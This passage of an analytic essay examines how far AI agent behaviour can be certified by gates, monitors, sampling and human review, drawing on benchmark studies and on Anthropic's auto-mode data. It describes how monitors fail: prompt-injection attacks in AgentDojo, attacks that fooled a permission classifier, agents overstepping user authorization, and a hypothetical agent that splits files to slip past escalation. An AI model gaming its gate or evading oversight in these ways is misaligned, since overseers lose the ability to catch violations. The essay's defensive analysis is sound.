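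Other research supports his suspicion that a panel and its judge share blind spots:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Better models may therefore make panels less independent.
- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.
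- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two different kinds of automated judge and found that they made mistakes in the same places.

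These studies concern wrong answers, whereas Rhodes asked which questions need a judge, but they still make it hard to treat agreement among models as independent confirmation. The same caution applies to Mazza and Levi's system, which compiles a policy into code and corrects the code against labels from a stronger model. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that using a model instead of a sound solver gives up formal guarantees.

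Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. To do this, the firm would need to ask people to sort a sample of predicates, including some that every model classifies as decidable.

### Would a more detailed rubric help?

If the models disagree because their instructions are vague, better instructions should help. Rhodes tested this with a longer rubric containing a four-step procedure, five rules for difficult cases and eight worked examples. He decided in advance that a fall of more than five percentage points in disagreement would count in favour of the objection, and on regulatory text the fall was much larger:

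| Source | Disagreement, original rubric | Disagreement, detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 65% | 34% |
| FINRA | 52% | 32% |
| Agent rules | 33% | 33% |
| Synthetic predicates | 23% | 11% |

The detailed rubric produced new consensus on 71 regulatory predicates, but that consensus was correct only 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% where the models had agreed without it. The comparison is partly unfair because the 71 predicates were the difficult ones. The detailed rubric did improve accuracy on them, since a simple majority of the models under the original rubric had been right on only 49.3%. But 74.6% of the 71 were decidable, so a router that called every one decidable would have been more accurate than either.

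Of the 30 mistakes, 29 were under-claims, which are the safe kind of error for the gate guarantee. The models had mostly learned to answer "judgment" more often. The longer rubric did not help on the agent's rules, where 12 predicates became contested and 12 others stopped being contested, leaving the total disagreement unchanged.

Rhodes then replaced the eight worked examples with eight others that were equally correct. The set of predicates on which the models newly agreed changed by about a third, and accuracy on that set rose to 75.9%. So the choice of examples partly determined where the line fell, much as the programmer's choice of $10,000 did, but this effect wasn't visible in the labels.

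### Limits of the study

The disagreement measurements are more reliable than the accuracy measurements. For the regulatory predicates, a language model supplied the "correct" labels. The 97.0%, 57.7% and 88.8% figures all depend on those labels, which could contain the same blind spots that Rhodes finds in reference judges. Kappa and the disagreement rates do not depend on the labels, because they only compare the four models with one another.

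Rhodes partly checked this against the labels of one human annotator, who sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Kappa was again low, from 0.34 to 0.48, and the models disagreed on 34% of the rules. But this time every model leaned towards under-claiming, so the finding that models err in opposite directions on regulation did not recur. Rhodes thinks this is because whole rules are less often decidable than single predicates. That may be right, but 53 rules and one annotator are too few to establish it.

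The evidence on agent rules is even more limited. All 73 predicates come from one credit agent, and only 24 count as needing judgment. The source marks 20 of those 24 as needing both a check and a judgment. Counting these 20 as decidable would leave only four judgment predicates, too few to give a meaningful over-claiming rate. Treating them as judgment predicates seems reasonable, since code alone would leave part of each one unassessed, but the size of the effect depends on that choice. Rhodes also tested COVER's checks on 36 records that he had generated himself.

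The choice of models also limits the study. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and the fifth model, which was trained to reason before answering, is small, with 14 billion parameters. It over-claimed on 92% of the agent's judgment predicates, which suggests that reasoning alone does not solve the problem, but this result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Rhodes is the paper's only author and works for a company, Confidential Core AI, so an independent replication with newer models and several human annotators would be valuable.

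### Kinds of predicate and individual cases

Rhodes classifies kinds of predicate, so even if all his figures are right, 65% is not the share of cases that a firm would have to escalate. A predicate that generally needs judgment can still have clear cases. "Material" is such a predicate, but nobody needs to ask the officer whether a $60,000 stake is material. In the firm's hypothetical year, materiality was borderline for 30% of conflicts, but the disclosure rule as a whole was undetermined for only 1.5%.

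The contested share isn't an upper or lower limit on escalations. If all four models classify a predicate as needing judgment, it isn't contested, but every case under it might need a ruling. The share also depends on the number of models. It was 54% for the AI Act with three models, and adding a model can't lower it.

COVER makes one decision for each predicate, so it would send every question of materiality to a judge, including the easy ones. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns users' corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules, has more options. It checks some rules with code and others with a model, uses some only as guidance, and leaves a rule inactive if its meaning remains ambiguous. Dropping an ambiguous rule may be acceptable for someone's coding preferences, but if the firm did this with the disclosure rule, the agent could ignore even clearly material conflicts.

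A three-valued specification instead divides the cases under a single predicate. The firm can check with code whether an ordinary stake is at most $500 or at least $50,000, and COVER's tests could help confirm that this code reads the share register and not the agent's own notes. The tests could not confirm that $500 is a sensible threshold, so someone with authority over the rule has to decide that, preferably before the agent starts work. The firm could then show several officers a sample of files with stakes just under $500 or just over $50,000, without telling them the thresholds. If one of them hesitates over a $450 stake, the lower threshold should move down.

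## How much of a system's behaviour can be certified?

Once someone has set the two thresholds, the firm can measure how much work its gate settles without the compliance officer. Certified coverage is the share of behaviour for which compliance follows from a proof and its stated assumptions, without a human ruling. The same agent could have certified coverage of 99% or 9%, depending on what the firm counts.

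### Rules, actions and harm

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions in a year. The gate settles 9,900 of them, and the other 100 are undetermined. The expected harm of an action is the chance that it breaks a rule multiplied by the damage if it does, assuming nobody checks it. Each settled action carries 0.01 units of expected harm and each undetermined one carries 10. The firm also has 40 rules, and code can settle every case under 12 of them. (All these figures are invented.)

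| Measure | Covered | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rules | 12 | 40 | 30% |
| Share of actions | 9,900 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Share of expected harm | 9,900 × 0.01 = 99 | 99 + 100 × 10 = 1,099 | 9% |

The share of rules is the easiest measure to calculate, because the firm can do it before the agent acts. But it can be badly misleading. The disclosure rule would count as uncovered because it contains the word "material", although it was undetermined for only 1.5% of conflicts in the hypothetical year used earlier.

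The share of actions predicts how many files the officer will get. The share of expected harm is closer to what a safety case needs, because it separates the harm covered by the proof from the harm that depends on her judgment. In this example, 91% of the expected harm depends on her judgment.

Harm estimates are rough, but the gap between 99% coverage by action and 9% coverage by harm doesn't depend on exact figures. If each undetermined action carried 1 unit of harm instead of 10, coverage by harm would rise to only about 50%. Coverage by harm can also be higher than coverage by action, for example when the settled actions include payments to accounts under sanctions and the undetermined ones concern the politeness of emails.

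These figures are of little use unless the firm also reports how much work the agent completes, because a gate that refuses every action settles every case and so has perfect coverage.

### Rules with many predicates

Coverage can fall quickly when a rule has several conditions. Suppose a rule permits an action only if ten conditions hold. If code can settle each condition in 90% of cases, and doubtful cases occur independently across conditions, it can settle all ten in only 0.9¹⁰ of cases, or about 35%.

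This overstates the loss, because one clearly failed condition is enough to forbid the action, regardless of the other nine. Suppose each condition clearly holds in 80% of cases, clearly fails in 10% and is doubtful in 10%. At least one condition clearly fails in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ of cases, or 65%, and all ten clearly hold in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The gate therefore settles 76% of cases, mostly by refusing. If the agent behaves better, so that each condition clearly fails only 1% of the time and clearly holds 89% of the time, coverage drops to 41%, because a single clear failure now settles few cases.

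Under the disclosure rule, by contrast, a timely disclosure is enough to settle a case, so coverage rises as the agent discloses more often.

The share of cases that code can fully settle also depends on how much the doubtful cases overlap across conditions. If there are ten conditions and each is doubtful in a tenth of cases, code can fully settle 90% of cases when the same cases are doubtful under every condition, but none when the doubtful cases never overlap. Doubts probably cluster somewhat, since a strange case such as the fund partly owned by the model company is likely to raise several questions at once. A firm should therefore count the cases in which every condition is settled rather than multiply the percentages for each condition, which assumes that the doubts are independent.

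### Agents under formal policies

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate that checks each of an agent's actions against rules written in Datalog, a logic language for reasoning about database facts. Its guarantee requires that every relevant action pass through the monitor and that the facts the monitor receives be accurate. These conditions are much like those of the gate guarantee. A Datalog policy can allow an action, deny it or do neither. FORGE handles this third verdict by applying a default that the operator chose in advance, without notifying a person.

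The researchers tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent must follow a written company policy. They turned the airline and retail policies, each hundreds of lines long, into several dozen rules apiece. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) attempted every task four times with the gate and four times without it.

| Domain | Runs with the gate | Runs with a blocked call | Task success without the gate | Task success with the gate |
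|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 600 | 68 | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail | 1,368 | 131 | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The airline gain came from the tasks where the gate intervened. Among the 33 task-model pairs with at least one blocked call, average success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. Among the other 117, it stayed at 84.8%. Blocking a call can evidently help an agent, because the agent gets a reason for the refusal and can try something else. However, one model, Gemini, did slightly worse overall, with its success rate on airline tasks falling from 82.5% to 81.0%.

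These figures measure task completion rather than compliance with the policy. Palumbo and colleagues audited the retail runs made without the gate and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those runs still received full marks because the benchmark mostly checks the final state of the database.

The encoded rules also left out part of the policy. Both companies forbid the agent to make more than one tool call at a time. A program could check this by counting, but neither the Datalog rules nor the benchmark's scoring included it. With the gate running, the agents broke this rule in 34.0% of the airline turns that used tools. This did not affect the guarantee, which covers only the rules written in Datalog. The firm should list its unencoded rules next to any coverage figure.

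Other rules became looser when translated into code. The airline's agent needs a customer's confirmation before it changes a booking, but the Datalog rule accepts a confirmation from any relevant earlier message, whichever booking it concerned. A customer who agrees to cancel one flight might therefore count as having agreed to cancel another. This is a small case of over-claiming that would raise measured coverage.

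A language model's judgment can also enter the proof as a fact. In a second deployment, a personal assistant was allowed to tell its owner's manager when the owner was free, but not why he was busy. A Datalog rule enforces this by calling a language model to judge whether a reply reveals a reason. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this check is probabilistic and that one missed mention of a doctor's appointment is a privacy breach. Such verdicts should not count towards certified coverage, even though the monitor returns them in the same format as the rest. Another rule in that deployment releases project results only after a vice-president's approval. Verdicts on that rule can be included, because the monitor only has to find the recorded approval.

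Strict enforcement can leave more tasks unfinished. The researchers also ran AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the documents an agent reads. With only a reminder of the user's request as a defence, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time, and the agent completed 83.7% of its tasks when nobody attacked it. Two policies brought the attack success rate below 1%. The stricter one, which blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, cut task completion to 33.2%. The other, which traces where each part of an action came from, cut it to 62.5%. After the researchers discounted attacks whose tool calls FORGE had entirely blocked, the remaining successes concerned what the agent wrote in its final reply, which the monitor did not check. A coverage figure based on tool calls therefore leaves out what the agent writes, which is also part of its behaviour.

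### Four rules and a test of each

A firm can get most of the benefit from a few rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used only four on the same airline tasks. Each rule was a short program that read the database before a change and allowed or rejected that change. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, but the researchers had written the rules for these same tasks.

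They then compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. A block was correct if the reference solution also avoided that change. The results below come from pooled runs:

| Rule | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Keep baggage changes within the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
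| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage rule was almost always wrong when it acted, but a count of settled actions would still include its 42 verdicts, so coverage has to be reported with an accuracy figure for each rule. Wrongly blocking a permitted change at least doesn't break the gate guarantee. Letting an action go ahead when one of the programs crashed, as the system did, could break it. Reddy and colleagues did this to avoid needless blocks, but a firm that wants a guarantee would have to send those cases to a person.

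The size of the gain depended on the mix of tasks. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 tasks where a rule fired, and by 5.0 points on the other 24, a difference that chance could explain. On eight tasks chosen because they tempted the agent to break these rules, the gain was 30 points. On a sample of retail tasks, where the company's own software already rejects many forbidden changes, there was no gain. A coverage figure from one firm's caseload is therefore weak evidence of coverage at another.

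Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the database and the proposed call, such as the three-day deadline. They leave out anything that needs legal interpretation or human judgment, such as what counts as "material", so their results don't cover that part of a policy.

Even checkable requirements can be hard to find in the written policy. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, generated checks that return satisfied, violated or unknown, where unknown means that the agent's record does not yet contain enough information. On a telecom version of the benchmark, checks based on the policy document raised a small model's score from 32% to 42%. The researchers then studied a few of the agent's runs and added checks for requirements the document had missed or misstated, which raised the score to 71%. For example, the policy allowed a data top-up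 of at most 2 GB, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB, so an agent that added less would follow the policy and still fail the task.

They also used code to enforce a policy that warned against "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information". Nobody had defined "necessary", so the checks erred towards blocking, and the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely. In effect, the checks applied the strict reading and had no way to refer borderline cases to a person.

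### Web accessibility: an older example

People who test websites for accessibility have long divided the work between software and human judgment. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out criteria a page should meet so that people with disabilities can use it. A testing tool can pass an item, fail it or flag it for a person to check. For instance, software can measure whether text contrasts enough with its background, but a person has to judge whether the description of a photograph is any good.

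Experts used to say that automated tools cover 20% to 30% of accessibility. *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report*, published by Deque, which makes such tools, puts the figure at 57.38% because it counts individual problems rather than criteria. Deque's tools found problems under 16 of 50 criteria, or 32%, close to the traditional figure. But they found 169,242 of the 294,958 individual problems in a sample of more than 13,000 pages, because the criteria that software can check account for many of the problems that occur.

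| Criterion | Problems | Share found by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Text contrast | 88,714 | 83% |
| Page code parses correctly | 34,488 | 90% |
| Everything works from a keyboard | 9,412 | 2% |
| Keyboard focus moves in a sensible order | 9,553 | 0% |
| No keyboard trap | 377 | 0% |

Text contrast alone makes up 30% of the problems, and without it the tools' share falls to about 46%. Keyboard traps are rare, but they can leave someone who can't use a mouse stuck on one part of a page, and the tools found none of the 377. Deque counts problems to predict how much work they will take to fix. Weighting them by harm could give quite a different result, as it did for the agent with 10,000 actions.

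Deque reports that it included only a page's first audit, counted a fault in a shared header once however many pages repeated it, and left out items that tools had only flagged for a person to review. Leaving out the flagged items lowers the tools' score, but it seems right, since a person still has to decide whether each one is a fault.

*What Does X% of Issues Mean?* (Roselli, 2022, later updated) reports a talk in which the accessibility specialist Steve Faulkner criticised the change of measure. He complained that coverage had nearly doubled because Deque changed the calculation. He also said that coverage falls to 31% without the parsing criterion, which is no longer part of WCAG, according to HTTP Archive, a project that surveys the state of the web. That figure doesn't match Deque's own table, which gives about 53% after the same removal. His broader complaint is fair, since the headline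 figure could rise without any improvement in the tools.

The 57% figure is the share of known failures that software found. Certified coverage is the share of behaviour that software can show to be compliant, so a tool that finds 57% of a site's problems has not certified 57% of the site, or any single page. The total also omits problems that both the software and the auditors missed. The agent studies have a similar weakness, because a count of blocked violations does not include those that got through.

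New rules can raise the share of problems that tools detect automatically. axe-con's *The State of Accessibility 2025* (2025), a set of vendor slides, advertises a ruleset that covers up to another 10% of problems by volume. That is a marketing claim, but tools can make this kind of progress even though software can't judge a photograph's description.

### Sampling when there is no proof

The gate guarantee assumes that the tests for clear cases are correct, and no proof can establish that a $400 stake is immaterial. The firm can instead have officers examine a random sample of the files its agent closed automatically. This statistical certification is weaker than proof because it puts an upper bound on the error rate but does not rule out any particular error.

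The arithmetic is simple if the officers find no mistakes. Suppose a share p of the closures is wrong. The chance of finding no error in n random checks is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

When the true error rate p is 3/n, the chance that n checks find no mistakes is about 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the firm can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. The firm needs about 300 clean checks to claim a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%. If the checks find a single mistake, the 0.1% claim requires roughly 4,700 checks.

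All 161 blocks made by the airline cancellation rule were correct. If they were independent random draws, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.9% of the rule's blocks are mistaken. But the blocks weren't independent, because agents attempted the same 50 tasks repeatedly and sometimes ran into the same block several times in one attempt, so the evidence is weaker. The figure also doesn't account for forbidden cancellations that the rule failed to block.

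A random sample can provide good evidence about ordinary files but little about dangerous ones. Suppose 1% of the automatically closed files account for most of the harm. A sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 only shows that the error rate among such files is below about 10%. The firm would do better to sample high-harm files separately, although it may take years to accumulate 3,000 of them.

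### Choosing which cases to answer

The firm might also want a language model to handle some borderline conflicts by predicting what the officer would say. In selective classification, a classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold λ and otherwise abstains. Raising λ reduces the number of answers. If answers with higher confidence are more often correct, it also reduces the share of answers that are wrong.

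Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose λ with a guarantee. Their classifier is a language model that reads two pieces of text and predicts which one most people would prefer. They proceed in three steps:

1. Collect a random sample of cases on which people have already given their preferences.
2. Set λ very high and calculate an upper limit on how often the model disagrees with people when it answers.
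3. Lower λ in small steps for as long as this limit stays within the acceptable rate of disagreement α.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold then satisfies

P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The δ allows for an unlucky sample. In the main experiments it was 10%, and the sample contained 500 cases. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different random samples:

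| Task | Target agreement | Share of cases answered | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The last row used a measure of confidence that takes less computation. When GPT-4 judged every chatbot comparison, it agreed with people on about 78% of them. The guarantee therefore comes from declining to answer some questions, and a stricter target requires declining more.

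The upper limit in the second step is essential. When the researchers instead chose the lowest threshold that met the target in the sample, without allowing for chance, GPT-4 met the 90% target on summaries in only 47.5% of runs.

Showing the model examples of several people's preferences and checking whether its answers changed produced better confidence scores. People also disagreed more often on the cases where the system abstained, with an average of 81.5% siding with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the cases it answered. Its abstentions thus track human disagreement to some extent, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to recognize borderline cases.

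But this guarantee is much weaker than the gate guarantee. At a 90% target, the model could disagree with people on 1,000 of every 10,000 cases it answers. Those disagreements might all involve one type of case, such as options held by a relative, because the guarantee applies only to the average. A compliance officer would probably want a far stricter target, which a sample of 500 cannot support. Even with no disagreements, the sample would show only that the disagreement rate is below about 0.5%, at 90% confidence. Because the guarantee concerns agreement with people, it can show that a model predicts officers' rulings on "material" well, but not that the rule settles those cases. The firm should therefore report those cases separately from certified coverage.

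### When the agent's behaviour changes

All the statistical figures assume that future cases will resemble the sample. That assumption can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a new model handling files differently or a rising market pushing many stakes over $500.

Jung and colleagues tested a mild change of this kind. They chose thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and applied them to answers from another. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. However, nobody had trained the second group to win the judge's approval.

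Training could produce a more serious change. Suppose the firm rewards its agent for closing files without escalating them. One adviser owns $2,000 of shares in a company, spread over four accounts of $500 each. The agent learns to open a separate file for each account, and the gate closes all four automatically. Every number in those files is true. Coverage, measured by the share of actions, has risen, but the officer never sees a conflict that should have been escalated.

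The flaw was in the firm's test for clearly permitted cases, which checked each holding separately when it should have added them up. This may have caused no trouble while agents opened one file per company, and 3,000 random checks from that period might have found no examples. Once an agent has a reason to look for such gaps, a type of error that made up 0.01% of cases could become common. A correct test would still work, because the gate guarantee applies to each action regardless of how often it occurs. But people may not discover that a test is wrong until an agent exploits it.

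None of the experiments described here trained an agent against its own gate, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be. Pérez-Acle's results also suggest such an effect, since his random programs caused little trouble while the ones he built to defeat a gatekeeper always succeeded.

A milder form of the pressure arises whenever an agent can try again after a refusal. The personal assistant described earlier uses the reason for a rejection to rewrite its reply. This usually makes the reply more compliant, and in the researchers' example it removed the doctor's appointment. But if the model checking the replies missed 5% of violations, independently each time, an agent that submitted five bad replies would get at least one through 23% of the time. A firm that relies on a model for part of its gate should limit attempts and then send the case to a person.

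Checks on recorded facts are more reliable, because rewording a request does not change the facts. In one of the airline tasks, the customer lies to get a cancellation the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues' agents handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 attempts with the rules in place and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the cancellation rule depends on the booking record rather than on what the customer says. This protection is lost if the agent can write to the record.

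The firm can check whether its agent has moved towards the lines. If the share of files recording a stake between $400 and $500 rises from 4% before deployment to 12% a year later (invented figures), somebody should find out why, even if each file looks fine. Officers should keep sampling closed files after deployment, with extra checks just below $500, and start a new sample whenever the agent's model, instructions or rewards change.

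Coverage is a poor target for the same reason. HTTP Archive gives accessibility testers a similar warning, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. An engineer under pressure to raise coverage could simply move the lower threshold from $500 to $5,000.

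## What does frequent escalation cost?

Each escalated file takes the compliance officer's time, delays the agent, and uses up attention she needs for the next file. The time is easy to calculate, but the lost attention is harder to measure and may do the most harm. A tired reviewer approves files she would otherwise have stopped, and the records still show a human approval.

### Reviewer time

Suppose 30,000 agents run at once, each escalates one case an hour, and each case takes a person two minutes to review. Together they create 60,000 minutes of work every hour, so 1,000 people would have to review cases without pause. If the agents run day and night and each reviewer works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, the operator would have to employ 4,200 people, and more to cover breaks and holidays.

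The two minutes and the hourly case are assumptions, but the number of agents comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post in which the maker of the Claude models describes its own use of AI. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000 of the month's more than a billion decisions.

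If both figures cover the same agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, so one escalation an hour would be only about 2% of them. The table shows how many people would have to be reviewing at any moment, at two minutes a case:

| Share of decisions sent to a person | Cases in the month | Reviewers at work at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 million | 900 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 45 |
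| 1 in 47,000 | 21,000 | 1 |

A gate that settled 98% of these decisions would therefore still need about 900 people at work around the clock. Anthropic keeps human work far below that level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second monitor checks agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those reach a person. A company can thus make the human workload very small, but these figures don't measure whether the right 50 cases reach people.

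The financial firm has far less to review. In the hypothetical year used earlier, the disclosure rule left 15 of 1,000 conflicts undetermined, which would take half an hour in total to review.

### Delay

A thousand reviewers would keep up only if cases arrived at perfectly even intervals. Real cases arrive in bunches, and reviewers with no slack never clear the backlog. Take a single officer who needs two minutes per file on average. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where arrivals and review times vary at random, a file waits on average

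2 minutes × u / (1 − u)

before she opens it, where u is the share of her time she spends reviewing.

| Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |

A larger team has shorter waits at the same workload, since any free reviewer can take the next file. But if a manager cuts the number of reviewers because they are idle for part of the day, the wait will grow, perhaps by a lot.

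The harm from waiting for a reviewer depends on the action. An agent can hold a disclosure due in three business days for an afternoon and work on other files in the meantime, but a client's order to sell shares in a falling market needs immediate action. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of design guidance, warns that agents may stall indefinitely when reviewers are away. It recommends monitoring queue length and, when a case goes unanswered, sending it to a second reviewer or applying a safe default.

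Delay also matters more as agents get faster. Suppose an agent spends 54 minutes on a task and a reviewer spends 6. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the total time falls from 60 minutes to 11.4, and review takes up more than half of it. Amdahl's law describes this limit on the gain from speeding up one part of a process. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

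### Lost attention

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compare it to browser warnings about insecure websites, which users clicked through more than 90% of the time. They surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. A single request such as "refactor the authentication module" could produce dozens of prompts.

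The largest body of data on the problem comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action.

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. If only 3% of the prompts deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) The company also ran the classifier on the same commands. The post gives the totals and the two cells where the tester and the classifier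 disagreed, and subtraction supplies the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone, because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught.

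They also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

These numbers may not apply directly to a compliance officer, for several reasons. Anthropic built the classifier and published the study to support making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a careless approval had little consequence for them, whereas an officer may lose her job over one. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they didn't know what the study measured. The fall from 17% to 5% may also have more than one cause. People who reach their fiftieth prompt may be those who click quickly, and the post does not say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random.

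The most important limit here is that the commands were clearly dangerous, so the firm's gate would never have sent them to the officer. The study didn't measure how reviewers handle borderline cases. Those may hold her attention better than routine commands, but they also take more thought, so a reviewer who has stopped reading could do even worse on them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The stakes in these sessions were real, but users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the mode caused the difference.

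Research from outside the company also points to fatigue, though not to an effect of the same size. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, which spares them hundreds of prompts a session, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed. One prompt was for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

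### When more review makes a system less safe

If each review tires the reviewer, more dangerous actions may get through as the gate escalates more often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately difficult. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, then her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With C at 25, she has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

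| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that run at that rate | Dangerous actions that run if every action goes to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in every row. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, which nobody fitted to real people. His assumption that the reviewer starts out perfect looks generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early in a session. The simulation is still useful because it shows that the reviewer's error rate depends on how often the gate escalates to her. A safety case that measures her accuracy on ten files therefore doesn't show how accurate she will be when she is sent three hundred.

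### Models in place of reviewers

Another way to avoid tiring people is to let a model make more of the decisions. Wang and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, no deployed agent product relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That soon changed. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions, as the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. A person still gets involved when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

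Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version. Built-in rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project. Everything else goes to the classifier, which makes a fast yes-or-no decision and tends to err towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model checks again, reasoning in more detail. On 10,000 ordinary actions by employees, this second check cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 9% to 30%.

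In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. This matters for three-valued specifications because whether "clean up" covers that action is a question about how far a loose phrase extends.

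Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of the system on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, which made the user's aim clear but did not fully specify the target, the possible damage or the level of risk. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something. The system missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Some of the missed actions were file edits that the classifier never examined. Among the 160 actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authorization and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

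| Test of the classifier | Dangerous or unauthorized actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands, August 2026 | 11% | Not reported |
| Real cases of overreach, earlier version | 17% | 0.4% (on separate ordinary actions) |
| Ambiguous tasks, early version, actions it examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The rows come from different versions and different kinds of action, so they are not directly comparable. The classifier has also improved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks finding attacks that fooled it. After changes, the classifier caught about half of a separate set of attacks it had previously missed. Nobody seems to have repeated the ambiguous tasks with the newer version or given them to human reviewers.

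For now, the evidence favours a classifier over a tired person for clearly dangerous actions, which a well-built gate should block anyway. It doesn't show that a classifier can replace the officer on borderline actions. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and its August post still recommends that people review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

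### When is review worth its cost?

The firm can work out which cases to escalate by comparing the expected cost of letting an action run, blocking it and reviewing it. Let

- p be the probability that the action is forbidden,
- L the loss if a forbidden action runs,
- B the loss from blocking a permitted action,
- c the cost of a review, and
- m the share of forbidden actions that the reviewer misses.

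To keep the formulas short, assume that the reviewer always approves permitted actions.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Let it run | pL |
| Block it | (1 − p)B |
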